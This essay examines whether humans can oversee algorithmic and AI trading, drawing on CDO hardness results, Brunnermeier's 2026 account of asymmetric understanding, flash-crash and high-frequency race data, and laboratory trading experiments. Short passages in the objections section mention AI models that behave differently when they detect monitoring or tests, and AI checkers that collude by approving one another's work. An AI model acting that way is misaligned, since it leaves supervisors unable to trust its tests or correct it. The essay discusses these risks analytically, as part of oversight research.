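Buyers may not be able to prove fraud afterwards either. When lemons always default, entire classes fail, which exposes the fraud. But some good classes may do as badly as the lemons, which then stay hidden among them. In *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, a set of slides from January 2010, Arora, Barak and colleagues called it a "devastating" result that a cheated buyer seemed unable to prove her case in court. Their more careful 2012 version derives this result from a further unproven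 assumption and a different kind of random diagram.

There is little evidence that sellers have hidden loans in this way. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller to pick especially bad mortgages for a product called Abacus, whose buyers lost almost $1 billion. According to the 2011 article, the buyers did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages. Keeping that secret required no computational disguise. Rating agencies, according to the same article, used simple simulations that did not look for hidden patterns of this kind.

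### Contracts that buyers can check

A bank that puts all its loans into a single CDO cannot manipulate which loans go where. For banks that need many CDOs, Arora and colleagues suggest a different payout rule as a "proof of concept". The rule groups the loans into threes and takes the majority result in each group, then does the same with those results, and so on until one remains. Take a pool of 6,561 loans, each with an even chance of default. If 81 of them are lemons, the chance that most of the pool defaults rises from 50% to 84%. Under the majority rule, the same 81 lemons can raise the chance of a bad result to at most 66%. The seller would need more lemons to get the same effect, and a larger group is easier to find. But two pools with the same number of defaults could then pay different amounts, which investors might not like.

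*Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) keeps the payout the same but changes how assets are assigned to CDOs. The seller must follow a published plan based on an expander graph, a diagram in which every small set of assets connects to many different CDOs. Suppose each asset belongs to 10 CDOs and any 20 assets reach at least 180 different CDOs, out of a possible 200. Then at least 160 CDOs contain exactly one of the 20. A seller with 20 lemons can still choose their places in the plan, but cannot concentrate them in a few CDOs. In this example, Zuckerman's bound limits the effect of the seller's choice on a tranche's total value to a fifth of what it might otherwise be.

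Buyers no longer need to solve the densest subgraph problem, which is still hard. They only have to check that the seller followed the plan, which is easy. The proof allows for defaults that rise together in a recession, but it requires each asset to belong to fairly few CDOs. Somebody also has to impose the plan, although Zuckerman thinks sellers might adopt it voluntarily to attract buyers.

### Brunnermeier's definition of understanding

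In the CDO model, if an employee leaked the list of lemon classes to a buyer, the buyer could count them in each CDO and quickly find the trap. Brunnermeier has since turned to cases in which no such list would help, because the two sides do not think in the same terms. He set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's August conference at Jackson Hole. The paper is a working outline and deliberately describes an extreme scenario. He thinks AI's advantages for finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, "likely outweigh the downside risks".

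He defines understanding relative to a question. A person understands something if her picture of the world gives an answer that no further correct detail about the underlying mechanisms would change. The question also specifies the changes in circumstances that the answer must survive and the error it may contain. Let M be her picture, M′ any correct and more detailed version of it, *i* any of those changes, *a* the answer and ε the permitted error. Understanding then requires:

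|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

A supervisor with a year of results from a trading program may understand it well enough to predict its earnings next month if the market stays the same. But the same record may mislead her about what the program will do after the exchange changes its rules. She can discover that she doesn't understand the program well enough to answer such a question, but she can never be certain that she does, because someone may later find a detail that overturns her answer.

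Asymmetric understanding means that one party's picture of how a second party will respond passes this test, while the second party's best available picture of the first fails it. This goes further than asymmetric information. Two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because they have seen different data, but each knows what the other means by a rate rise, so they can compare evidence or write a contract. Brunnermeier argues that with an AI agent, the decision rule itself is hidden and may not translate into any concepts that people have.

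Opacity alone does not create an asymmetry of understanding. An erratic program that nobody can interpret still understands nothing, and when two programs cannot interpret each other, the lack of understanding is mutual.

Nobody has ever understood the whole of a bank, so Brunnermeier's third definition covers collective understanding. A group understands something collectively if its members' partial knowledge, taken together, passes the test, and if institutions that the members can justifiably trust combine that knowledge. The trust is justified only if each part is understood by at least one member and the institutions can judge performance and detect and punish deviations. Brunnermeier studies the case in which AI's understanding exceeds even this collective human understanding.

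Aspirin is his example of successful trust without a full explanation. Doctors used it from 1899, but scientists did not explain how it worked until 1971, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. By his definition, society already understood aspirin for the questions that mattered before 1971, because its effects were stable, scientific institutions had tested them, and a drug cannot adapt its behaviour or fake the evidence.

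His example of asymmetry is a move in the board game Go, from the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake and saw its value only later. The move helped AlphaGo win. Brunnermeier says that both parts of his definition held when AlphaGo played it, because AlphaGo understood the game and the experts misread it.

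The AlphaGo example fits Brunnermeier's definition less well than he suggests. The definition depends on whether AlphaGo understood how its opponent would respond, but his evidence is that it had judged the position correctly. A player can be much stronger than an opponent without being good at predicting that opponent's moves. In a direct test in finance, people and AI agents would try to predict each other's trades in situations new to both. Brunnermeier reports no such test, though he calls for researchers to measure the gap between AI's understanding and society's.

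### Prices, shocks and dependence

Markets are useful partly because people can learn from prices. For example, a well-informed fund might buy a company's shares whenever it expects profits to rise, and other traders might know that its orders add 2 euros to the share price for each percentage point of expected growth. If the price then rises from 100 to 104 euros, they can infer that the fund expects profits to grow by 2%. If an AI agent replaces the fund and nobody knows how it turns information into orders, a price of 104 might reflect expected growth of 2% or 1%, or the agent's reaction to another program. Brunnermeier argues that many such agents, all adapting to one another, would make it impossible to read the market as a whole in this way.

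The argument gives good reason to think that people would learn less from prices, but it does not establish that prices would be less accurate. If agents compete to profit from good information, a price may be a fair estimate of a share's value even though nobody can say what moved it. An index fund that pays the market price would then be no worse off. Brunnermeier expects such passive investing to become less attractive, which would require prices to become less accurate too. Researchers could examine whether prices in markets with many AI agents become worse at forecasting company profits, or whether people only become worse at interpreting those prices.

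Brunnermeier also expects human traders to stop absorbing shocks. When a price drops for no good reason, buyers limit the fall. But a trader who cannot explain the drop will hesitate to buy, because bad news may lie behind it. Even if there is no bad news, AI agents may push the price down further, and she may have to sell before it recovers. He therefore thinks that people would supply less liquidity and sometimes make price swings worse. He treats flash crashes, such as the one of May 2010, as an early warning. He bases his argument on earlier theories of trading and does not test it on traders' behaviour. He also leaves open whether other programs would buy when people would not.

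Dependence on AI would make these problems harder to reverse. As firms delegate more decisions, AI companies learn from that use and build better systems, which encourages firms to delegate even more. Markets full of AI agents also become too complicated for people, which gives firms another reason to hand over decisions. People then forget the older methods and stop maintaining the equipment for them. Brunnermeier compares this to satellite navigation, which has made people worse at finding their way without it, and to the decline of cash. When a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash still worked.

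A kill switch might then be an "illusion", because human traders could not replace the liquidity that algorithms supply. If most firms also rented their models from a few suppliers, a single fault would affect them all at once. Bainbridge worried about operators losing their skills. Brunnermeier adds that even people who keep their skills may be unable to take over, because the trading venues and systems they would need have gone. He therefore wants, among other measures, a separate market to preserve human trading.

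### Objections, and how to settle them

Experts came to understand move 37, and they may come to understand AI traders too, but Brunnermeier argues that this could happen too late. He accepts that the asymmetry in Go ended once commentators understood the logic of the move, and he cites research showing that people's play became more original after AlphaGo. In finance, however, large traders might manoeuvre a central bank into a position where it has to lend to them, and officials would realise this only afterwards.

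Brunnermeier could add that Go is unusually easy to study, since its rules are fixed and every move is public. A trading firm may retrain its program before anyone can explain the old version. Researchers could measure how long independent experts take to learn to predict a program's responses in new situations, and compare that with how long the firm keeps the program in use. Brunnermeier's worry is justified if explanations usually come after the program has been replaced.

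Another objection is that people can test what a system does without knowing how it works, as they did with aspirin. Brunnermeier replies that drug trials work because a drug is stable, has a limited range of effects and cannot act strategically. An AI agent changes with each update, and its range of possible actions grows with its abilities. It may also behave differently when tested. He cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour in response to signs of monitoring, though he notes that the experiments do not show how common this is in ordinary use.

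This reply is strong for a general-purpose agent with wide powers but much weaker for many trading programs. A firm can freeze a program's weights and allow it only to send, amend and cancel orders in familiar instruments, which makes it more like a drug. Even then, the market around it can change, and a short test can miss a rare disaster. It would be useful to compare how the same version of a program performs in tests and in live trading. If the gap stays small when markets change, and when the program cannot recognise the tests, experts can rely on outcomes.

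Checking is often easier than deciding. Finding the two factors of 39,888,977 by hand takes a long search, but one multiplication confirms that they are 7,019 and 5,683. An expert might likewise check proposals that she could never have produced. Brunnermeier agrees that checking a single item usually remains easier than creating it, but expects the volume to overwhelm the checkers. Suppose that a financial product takes ten hours to design and one hour to check. One checker can keep up with ten designers, but if a machine designs a product every minute, keeping up takes 60 checkers. Brunnermeier adds that AI improves fastest in fields where checking is easy, such as mathematics and programming, because it can try ideas and learn from the results.

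His earlier work with Arora offers a better reply, which he does not use. A buyer can easily confirm a boobytrap once somebody points it out, but there is no known short proof that a portfolio contains none. Supervisors often have the same problem, because they need to know that a system has no serious fault and cannot establish that from a list of the faults they have found. For many trading decisions, there is also no quick calculation, like the multiplication, to confirm that a purchase was wise.

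Zuckerman's packaging plan shows that people can sometimes restore the advantage of checking by restricting the form of the contract. To test whether that advantage holds in a given task, researchers could plant faults in proposals and record how many the checkers find as the volume of proposals grows. If the checkers still find nearly all the faults at a cost the firm can afford, the objection stands for that task.

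Experts can also use AI to do the checking. Brunnermeier takes this seriously, but warns that similar models will make similar mistakes. Five checkers that each miss 10% of faults will all miss the same fault only once in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but once in ten if they are copies of one model. Checkers might also learn to approve one another's work, and somebody still has to judge whether to trust the panel. He concludes that such a panel can help only if supervisors deliberately keep the models different.

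People can test a checker they do not understand by scoring it on cases whose answers they already know, as a laboratory tests a scale against a known weight. The question of who checks the checkers is therefore less damaging than it looks. Brunnermeier could reply that an AI checker, unlike a scale, might recognise the test cases. Supervisors would therefore have to hide planted faults among real proposals and count how often all five checkers miss the same one. A rate near one in 100,000 would favour the objection, and a rate near one in ten would favour Brunnermeier.

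## Market data: machine speed against human reaction time

All of these checks take time, and in the fastest markets a trade is over before a person could start checking it. Researchers have measured how quickly prices jump and trading firms react. Some conclude that people no longer take part in trading at these speeds, but this is harder to establish than the speeds themselves.

### How quickly people react

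The figures for human speed in this research come from outside finance. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to realise that her king is in checkmate, before she moves a hand. It also reports that in many activities, the fastest anyone can notice a cue and physically react to it is about one second. Both figures come from earlier work, apparently a book on chess players' thinking and a note on drivers' reaction times, which are in the reference list of a related paper, *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017).

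A trader is likely to be slower than this. The grandmaster is already studying the board and checkmate is a familiar pattern, whereas the trader may be watching several programs at once. Bainbridge's evidence suggests that the trader's attention will also have drifted if almost nothing has happened for half an hour. One second is therefore an optimistic estimate of the time a trader needs to notice a fault and press a kill switch, and it includes no time to decide whether to press it.

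### Crashes that last less than a second

Johnson and colleagues searched for price jumps that were too short for people to react to. They used US share prices from several exchanges, recorded to the millisecond from 2006 to 2011. A fall counted as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up, lost more than 0.8%, and did so in less than 1.5 seconds. Upward spikes had to meet the same conditions in reverse.

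Johnson's team found 18,520 crashes and spikes. *Mini Flash Crashes*, a review of this research by Laly and Petitjean (2019), gives the same count for the version the team published in 2013 and dates the data from 3 January 2006 to 3 February 2011. The total works out to about 14 events per trading day across all the shares. One of the crashes lasted 25 milliseconds.

Johnson and colleagues also claimed that the market's behavior changes at roughly the speed of human reactions. They tested whether event sizes followed a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size of a move always divides its frequency by the same factor. Events longer than a second fitted this pattern very well. When they added shorter events, the fit broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They concluded that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which people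 no longer influence prices.

They explain the change with a model of *N* traders who watch the last *m* price moves. Each trader holds a few of the 2^(m+1) possible strategies and uses whichever has worked best. If 1,000 traders watch twelve moves, there are 8,192 strategies, so few traders use the same one, and the model's formula gives a typical price swing of about 30 units. But a program that must act within milliseconds has to be simple. If the traders watch only three moves, there are 16 strategies, and crowds of traders buy or sell together. The typical swing is then between 144 and 204 units.

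The model shows how simple programs could produce sudden jumps, but it does not show that they caused the jumps in the market data. Johnson and colleagues assumed that the crowded case represented machines and the uncrowded case represented a market that included people. Their price data did not identify the traders, and they acknowledged that they might need that information to rule out other explanations.

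### What a single order can do

Any definition of these events has an arbitrary cut-off. The 1.5-second limit excludes a case mentioned by Laly and Petitjean, in which a security fell by 6.5% and recovered in just under four seconds in October 2011. They use a limit of 2.5 seconds in their study. But the exact limit may not matter much. When Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) raised it from 1.5 to 2 seconds in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, they found less than 12% more events.

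A more serious problem is that one order can meet the definition without any other trader reacting. Suppose the order book for a share contains eleven bids for 50 shares each, spaced ten cents apart from 99.98 euros down to 98.98. A person could click once to sell 550 shares at any price. That order would use up all eleven bids, so the price would tick down ten times and fall by 1% almost instantly.

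Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, looked for signs of single large orders in 5,529 crashes and spikes in S&P 500 shares in 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the spikes, the best price in the order book moved by at least 0.5% in a single jump, which they attribute to one large order. In 40% of the crashes and 45% of the spikes, one jump was enough to pass the 0.8% threshold for an event. They conclude that most events did not need a chain of algorithms reacting to one another.

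Their evidence shows that a person could have started these events with a large order, but so could a program. Their timestamps were accurate only to the second, so they could not observe the timing of trades within each second. They also inferred the size of the order from its effect on the price, so calling it "large" is misleading. Henrichs and colleagues, who had finer timestamps, found that the biggest jumps tended to follow rather small amounts of trading, and that the gap between the best bid and the best offer widened before the events began. They suspect that traders of any kind cancel their standing orders, leaving gaps in the book that allow an ordinary order to move the price a long way.

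The frequency of these events does not clearly track the growth of machine trading either. Braun and colleagues' count works out at about 5.8 events per share per year. Henrichs and colleagues studied 100 heavily traded shares and found 526 events in 2014, or 5.3 per share, and 1,461 in 2021, or 14.6 per share. But 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on one day in January, during a short squeeze, when investors who have bet against a share rush to buy it back. Without them, the 2021 figure is 10.2 per share. The samples differ and 2008 was a crisis year, so the comparison is only rough.

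These criticisms weaken the claim that machines cause the jumps, but a human supervisor would still be too slow to intervene. Even if human orders had started all 18,520 events, nobody could have stopped the 25-millisecond crash once it began. A jump may also have reversed by the time the supervisor looks. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter of the events had almost fully reversed after one further trade, while about 30% had hardly reversed even after dozens of trades. A supervisor who sees a sudden drop therefore cannot assume it was a mistake that the market will correct.

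### Whether fast traders cushion the fall

Brunnermeier left open whether other programs would buy when people hesitate. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), whose study Laly and Petitjean summarise, offer a partial answer. They examined more than 45,000 extreme price moves on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009, using data that separated high-frequency firms from other traders. During these moves the high-frequency firms tended to supply liquidity, buying from traders who were rushing to sell or selling to those rushing to buy. Brogaard and colleagues found no evidence that these firms caused the moves.

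The pattern reversed when several shares jumped at once, with the high-frequency firms taking more liquidity than they supplied. Nasdaq handled only 30% to 40% of the trading in the sample, so the firms may have been supplying liquidity there while taking it elsewhere. A preliminary paper, *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs*, attributes the recovery after a crash to other traders and finds that high-frequency firms keep trading in the direction of the crash while the price recovers.

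These results do not directly contradict Johnson and colleagues, because Brogaard's team measured price moves over ten seconds and Johnson's events lasted less than 1.5 seconds. Brogaard's results suggest that supervisors have least reason to worry about an isolated jump in one share, which programs may absorb without help. A fall across many shares is more dangerous but can be slower. Laly and Petitjean point out that the Flash Crash of May 2010 lasted minutes, long enough for people to take part.

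### Races between trading firms

Price jumps are rare, but firms compete on speed all day. When a futures price changes in Chicago, for example, some offers to buy or sell shares in London go out of date. Fast firms rush to trade at the old prices, and those who made the offers rush to cancel them.

An ordinary order book record shows who got a trade but not who tried and was too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a record of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages and covered the 350 largest UK shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

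The study counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price and on the same side of the order book. At least one had to be trying to trade, while the others could be trying to trade or cancel. At least one attempt had to succeed and one had to fail. The messages had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

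Aquilina and colleagues set this last limit by adding the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction by any trader in the data, 29 microseconds. A second message that arrived 100 microseconds after the first would therefore normally count as part of a race, but one that arrived 300 microseconds later would not. They capped the limit at 500 microseconds.

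The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the average race was worth about £2. The races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for each share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. That figure rose to 44% under the broadest definition of a race, which allowed up to three milliseconds.

The median race lasted 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. These figures measure the time between the first successful message and the first failed one, which is the winner's lead over the loser, not the time either firm took to decide. The 29-microsecond figure is closer to a reaction time.

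Newer data from a futures exchange show similar speeds. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) analysed more than a year of market data from the Chicago exchange group CME. The exchange often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart, although it sent the resulting data packets at least 7.5 microseconds apart. A receiving program updated its copy of the order book in about one microsecond. However, updating an order book is only the first step towards a trading decision. Maciejewski is also a practitioner who was partly testing his own software.

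The table puts these times on one scale with the human ones.

| Event | Time | Number that would fit into one second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program updates its copy of the order book | about 1 microsecond | 1,000,000 | Maciejewski |
| Shortest gap between packets of futures data | about 7.5 microseconds | 133,000 | Maciejewski |
| Fastest reaction by a trading firm | 29 microseconds | 34,500 | Aquilina and colleagues |
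| Median race | 46 microseconds | 21,700 | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Mean race | 79 microseconds | 12,700 | Aquilina and colleagues |
| One of the fastest share-price crashes | 25 milliseconds | 40 | Johnson and colleagues |
| A grandmaster recognises checkmate | 650 milliseconds | 1.5 | Johnson and colleagues |
| A person notices a cue and acts | about 1 second | 1 | Johnson and colleagues |

Across all 350 shares there were about 71,500 races a day, or 2.3 a second on average, far fewer than the 21,700 that would fit into a second if they ran back to back. At one second each, one person would need about 20 hours to approve a day's races, so three people could in principle get through them in an 8.5-hour trading day. But a firm that waited one second for approval would lose a race decided by 46 microseconds, however many people it hired.

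Automated trading is also getting faster on cryptocurrency exchanges. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second trades in sequences that exploit price differences on these exchanges. On Binance, the delay for most of the volume in one common type of sequence fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to less than 10. Even the older delays were too short for a person to see the first trade and approve the second.

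### Slower machines

AI agents built on language models are probably much slower than these programs, because a language model writes its answer piece by piece and many designs pass each decision through several models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes systems with separate agents acting as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. No established figure exists for how long such a system takes to decide, and the time will vary with the models and how much text they exchange. If a decision took ten seconds, the fastest firm in the London data could have reacted more than 340,000 times in that time.

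Such an agent would be useless in a race but would suit decisions that can wait for a person's approval. The firm might also let the agent choose a strategy and have a faster program place the individual orders. A person could then approve the strategy, but not each order.

An agent's slowness is a weakness when it has to stop trading. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond. Commercial systems may have better controls. In the researchers' simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crash, which supports Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown. A person approving each sale might also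 have prevented it, but only by checking the headline as well as the agent's reasoning.

### Judging the program instead

A supervisor cannot approve fast trades one by one, but their speed gives her more evidence about the program. The most successful firm in the London data won 21% of the races, or about 15,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues found that about 20% of races were unprofitable when the race price was compared with the market price one second later. Suppose that 20% is also this firm's normal rate, and that a fault raises it to 22%. If the races are roughly independent, chance typically shifts the rate over 15,000 races by only about a third of a percentage point, so the supervisor can detect the change by the end of the day.

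As with the Sharpe ratio, this works for common faults but not for rare disasters. She also can't tell from the count what has gone wrong. Either a more volatile market or a software fault could raise the rate to 22%, and she would need to know which it was before deciding whether to switch the program off.

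## Controlled experiments: trading against algorithms and checking their advice

Exchange records show how fast trading programs react, but not how people would have fared against slower programs. In a laboratory, researchers can change one thing, such as the programs' speed, and measure the effect on people's profits. They can also set in advance what an asset is worth to each trader, so they can tell whether a trade was a good one.

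### A market with known values

Many of these experiments follow a design that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review by University of Bristol computer scientists for the British government, describes it in detail. The experimenter makes each participant a buyer or a seller, then privately tells each buyer the most he may pay for a unit and each seller the least she may accept. Participants earn the difference between their limit and the price they trade at. If a buyer with a limit of 250 and a seller with a limit of 150 agree on 190, the buyer earns 60 and the seller 40.

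Participants trade by posting and accepting bids and offers, as on an exchange. Because the experimenter set all the limits, she can calculate the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. She can also calculate how much each participant would earn if all trades took place at that price. A participant's efficiency is his actual profit divided by this amount.

The trader with the 140-euro loss could not tell whether her purchase had been wise. Smith's design removes that difficulty by assigning each participant a limit that sets what the asset is worth to them. Participants therefore skip the hardest part of a trader's job, estimating value, and the experiments test bargaining and timing far more than judgment about value.

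High scores in such a market require little intelligence. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, a survey by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder with programs that sent random orders but could not trade at a loss. The programs' markets still realised about 99% of the possible gains, much like markets of people. The market's rules account for most of this result, so it is more informative to look at how people and programs share the gains when they trade together.

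### Who earned more

Das and colleagues at IBM were the first to test people trading against algorithms in a controlled experiment, in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001). Each market had six people and six programs, and every program had a human counterpart with the same limits. In some sessions the programs used a method called Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP), which sets a target profit margin, raises it after a successful trade and lowers it after a failed one.

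The programs in the other sessions used recent orders to estimate how likely traders were to accept each price. For example, a program that may pay up to 250 might estimate a 30% chance that a seller will accept 190, a 60% chance for 200 and a 70% chance for 210. Its expected profits are then 18, 30 and 28, so it bids 200. Neither method resembles a modern learned model.

The programs outperformed people in all six experiments. The Foresight review reports that their average efficiency was 102.6%, against 87.6% for people. A program can score above 100% by buying below the equilibrium price, which gives it extra profit at the seller's expense. Both groups had the same potential profit, but people fell 12.4 points short of it while the programs exceeded it by only 2.6, so neither group collected most of the profit that people missed.

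This surprised the IBM researchers, because people and programs had each come close to perfect efficiency in separate markets. Mixing them kept prices away from equilibrium. The study was small, and according to the review nobody replicated it for a decade.

When the Bristol team changed one feature of the design, the result reversed. In Smith's version, all traders receive new money and assets at the same moment, so a fast program can take the best offers before anyone else reacts. The team instead spread the instructions out over a 20-minute market, with each trader receiving six every 170 seconds. Over ten sessions, people averaged an efficiency of 0.95 and programs 0.90, a statistically significant difference.

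The slower pace seems to have helped people. Programs completed most of their trades within two seconds of a new instruction, often by accepting whatever price was available. People tended to post an order and wait for someone to accept it. Waiting is profitable when new orders arrive slowly but costly when the best offers disappear immediately. The researchers warned that their schedule of instructions might have produced the result and did not conclude that people would beat these programs in real markets.

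### Students and professionals

Six of the ten sessions used postgraduates at Bristol who had analytical skills but no experience in finance. The other four used finance professionals recruited at a trading-technology conference in London. The sessions provide a rare chance to compare the two groups in the same market.

Both types of program earned less against the professionals than against the students. Prices also stayed closer to equilibrium in the professionals' markets when the programs used the older ZIP method, but that advantage disappeared with Adaptive Aggressive, a newer and better method. The team found no statistically significant difference in overall market efficiency between the two groups.

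Different incentives weaken the comparison between professionals and students. The best professional in each session won a tablet computer worth £400 and the other five got nothing, whereas every student received £20 and the top two received a bonus. A winner-takes-all prize may encourage bolder trading. The market also gave the professionals little chance to use what they knew, since it had no news, companies or clients. Ten minutes of instruction and 20 minutes of trading could not reproduce years of work on a trading desk, and the rules prevented anyone from trading at a loss. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that experience helps people trade against programs.

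### What happens when the programs speed up

Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, in *Too Fast Too Furious* (2012), used the same slow supply of instructions to test the effect of speed directly. Each session again had six people and six programs. The programs all used the Adaptive Aggressive method, and acted once every ten seconds in four sessions and every tenth of a second in the other three.

| Average efficiency | Programs act every 10 seconds | Programs act every 0.1 seconds |
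|---|---|---|
| People | 0.963 | 0.906 |
| Programs | 0.957 | 0.966 |
| Whole market | 0.960 | 0.936 |

The programs' efficiency rose only slightly when they were a hundred times faster, and the rise was not statistically significant. People's efficiency fell by nearly six points. Much of what people lost was therefore lost to the market as a whole, as in the IBM experiments.

Cartlidge and colleagues suggest that people could take slow programs into account when planning their trades. The fast programs may have confused people, or the programs' orders may have come and gone too quickly to matter. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it recorded only what people did, not what they noticed.

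There were only seven sessions, but people's efficiency was lowest in the three fast ones, which is as clear a result as seven sessions can give. There are 35 ways to choose which three of seven sessions come last, so chance alone would produce this result once in 35 times, or 2.9% of the time. Cartlidge and colleagues report that figure as the significance level. They also report 42 participants, all postgraduates without trading experience. To save money, some participants played three sessions in a row, so the sessions may not have been fully independent.

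Bao and colleagues describe a later study by Cartlidge and Cliff that compared trading programs at four speeds and found no steady relationship between speed and the programs' lead over people. The lead was large when the programs acted every 0.1 seconds, smaller at one second, larger again at five and small at ten.

Speed can hurt the programs. Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) confirmed IBM's result for markets in which people and fast ZIP programs were equally represented among buyers and sellers. In unbalanced markets, and in those with only one or two traders on one side, the fast programs fell into a "speed trap", and both people and slower programs did better. Earlier work by Gjerstad, summarised by Bao and colleagues, suggests that this happens because a buyer that keeps sending new bids pushes up the price it has to pay. If several such programs are bidding to buy from one person,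 she only needs to wait while they outbid one another.

According to Bao and colleagues, Cartlidge and Cliff argue in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments* that there is a "robot phase transition" above a certain speed, where people can no longer take part and programs trade only with one another. This is close to the "all-machine phase" that Johnson and colleagues inferred from share prices. An advantage of the laboratory is that the experimenters know which traders are people. In the Bristol sessions with students and fast Adaptive Aggressive programs, more than a quarter of all trades were between two programs in the first two seconds after a new instruction. People still made money in those sessions, so missing the early trades did not exclude them from the market.

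Bao and colleagues conclude that programs, especially fast ones, frequently beat people in simple markets but may do worse in more complex ones. Whether programs win depends on how orders arrive, how many traders are on each side and how the programs behave.

### Crashes and manipulation

Supervisors need good judgment most when a market is in trouble. In a 2010 experiment that Bao and colleagues describe, Feldman and Friedman let people and programs trade an asset in markets that could crash. The programs adjusted their holdings as their expected profits changed. People generally earned less than the programs but could do better during crashes. They also tended to sell faster after a loss.

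This gives some support to Daníelsson and colleagues' view that people cope better than machines with unusual conditions. But the people in the experiment were protecting their own money. A trader who sells early in a crash limits her loss but may push the price down further for everyone else. In the small markets, with five people and five programs, people tended to destabilise prices. The programs were also simple, so a system that could recognise a crash might have sold just as quickly.

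Manipulation is harder for people to deal with, because they have to infer another trader's purpose from its orders. Veiga and Vorsatz tested this in 2009 with an asset that was worth either a high or a low amount. Four of the twelve participants knew which, and the others had to guess from the trading. A program began buying 25 seconds after the market opened. It kept outbidding the best bid until it held 10 of the 24 shares, and later sold them all. The participants knew that a program was present but not what it was trying to do.

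The program kept the price from reflecting the asset's true value when that value was low, but did no visible harm when it was high, because it was then pushing the price in the right direction. Uninformed participants were understandably misled, since someone who knew the asset was valuable would also have bought eagerly, and the rising bids could have come from either an informed buyer or a manipulator.

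The program usually lost money. A firm that judged it only by its profit would have seen a bad strategy and might have missed the damage to the market. Bao and colleagues want regulators to register trading programs, with a description in words as well as the code, and test them before approval. They also ask whether people who knew the manipulator's strategy could have counteracted it. If so, disclosure would make oversight easier, but existing experiments do not settle this.

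### How people trade when they expect a machine

People may also change their behaviour merely because they think a program is trading. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested this with a design that reliably produces price bubbles. Six participants trade an asset over 15 rounds. After each round, the asset pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 units of experimental money, with equal probability. The average payment is 24, so the asset is worth 15 × 24 = 360 at the start and 24 less after each round. Participants have a printed table of these values, yet the price in such markets often rises far above them before it collapses.

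The researchers first asked a small group how they thought a trading program would behave. They made a word cloud from the most common words in the answers, showed it to 216 new participants, and told them that the program behaved this way. A third of these participants then learned that they would trade only with people. The others learned that a program might be present, and it was present for half of them.

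The important comparison is between the first group and the group that expected a program but did not have one. Each group had 12 markets with only human traders, and only their expectations differed. Bubbles were clearly smaller when participants expected a program. The published version, *Bubbles in hybrid markets* (Farjam and Kirchkamp, 2018), reports the same result.

A trader who pays more than an asset is worth needs to find someone who will pay even more. If she thinks some of the other traders are rational programs, she has less hope of finding such a buyer, which may explain the smaller bubbles. This does not mean that participants understood any program, since their beliefs about the programs were based only on other people's guesses. Those beliefs encouraged sensible trading in this case, but a mistaken belief, such as that programs always buy after a fall, could just as easily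 encourage recklessness.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the effect. Grossklags and Schmidt ran 18 sessions, some of them with a program that exploited price differences. Markets with the program were more efficient than markets of people alone if participants knew about it, and less efficient if they did not. Angerer and colleagues told participants that a program might be present, without describing its strategy, and found no effect.

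Leal and Hanaki told some participants that they might face a program that supplied liquidity, and others that they might face one that exploited people through spoofing. Both groups' initial price forecasts were higher and more variable than those of participants who heard nothing about programs, but the two groups differed little from each other. Bao and colleagues call the evidence on such announcements mixed and think their effects depend heavily on wording.

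Knowing a program's exact rule seems to affect traders more than a vague warning does. Akiyama and colleagues placed one person among five programs and told her that they traded only at the asset's true value. Farjam and Kirchkamp report that no bubbles formed, which is unsurprising because the programs made up most of the market and would not join a bubble. Real firms keep their strategies secret, so a trader on an exchange is in a position more like that of the participants with the word cloud.

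### Putting people in charge of the programs

In most of these experiments the programs were opponents, but University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes a study in which participants could launch, stop and replace a set of simple trading robots whenever they liked, while still trading by hand. The market was the same bubble-prone kind. According to Bao and colleagues, one robot offered to buy or sell five cents from a target price the participant chose. Another waited for an order at least that attractive and accepted it.

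About 67% to 80% of trades involved a robot, but Bao and colleagues report that participants who used robots earned no more than those who traded by hand. Bubbles were as large and as frequent as in markets without robots. Flash crashes and sudden price surges also occurred in the early periods, but not in markets where everyone traded by hand.

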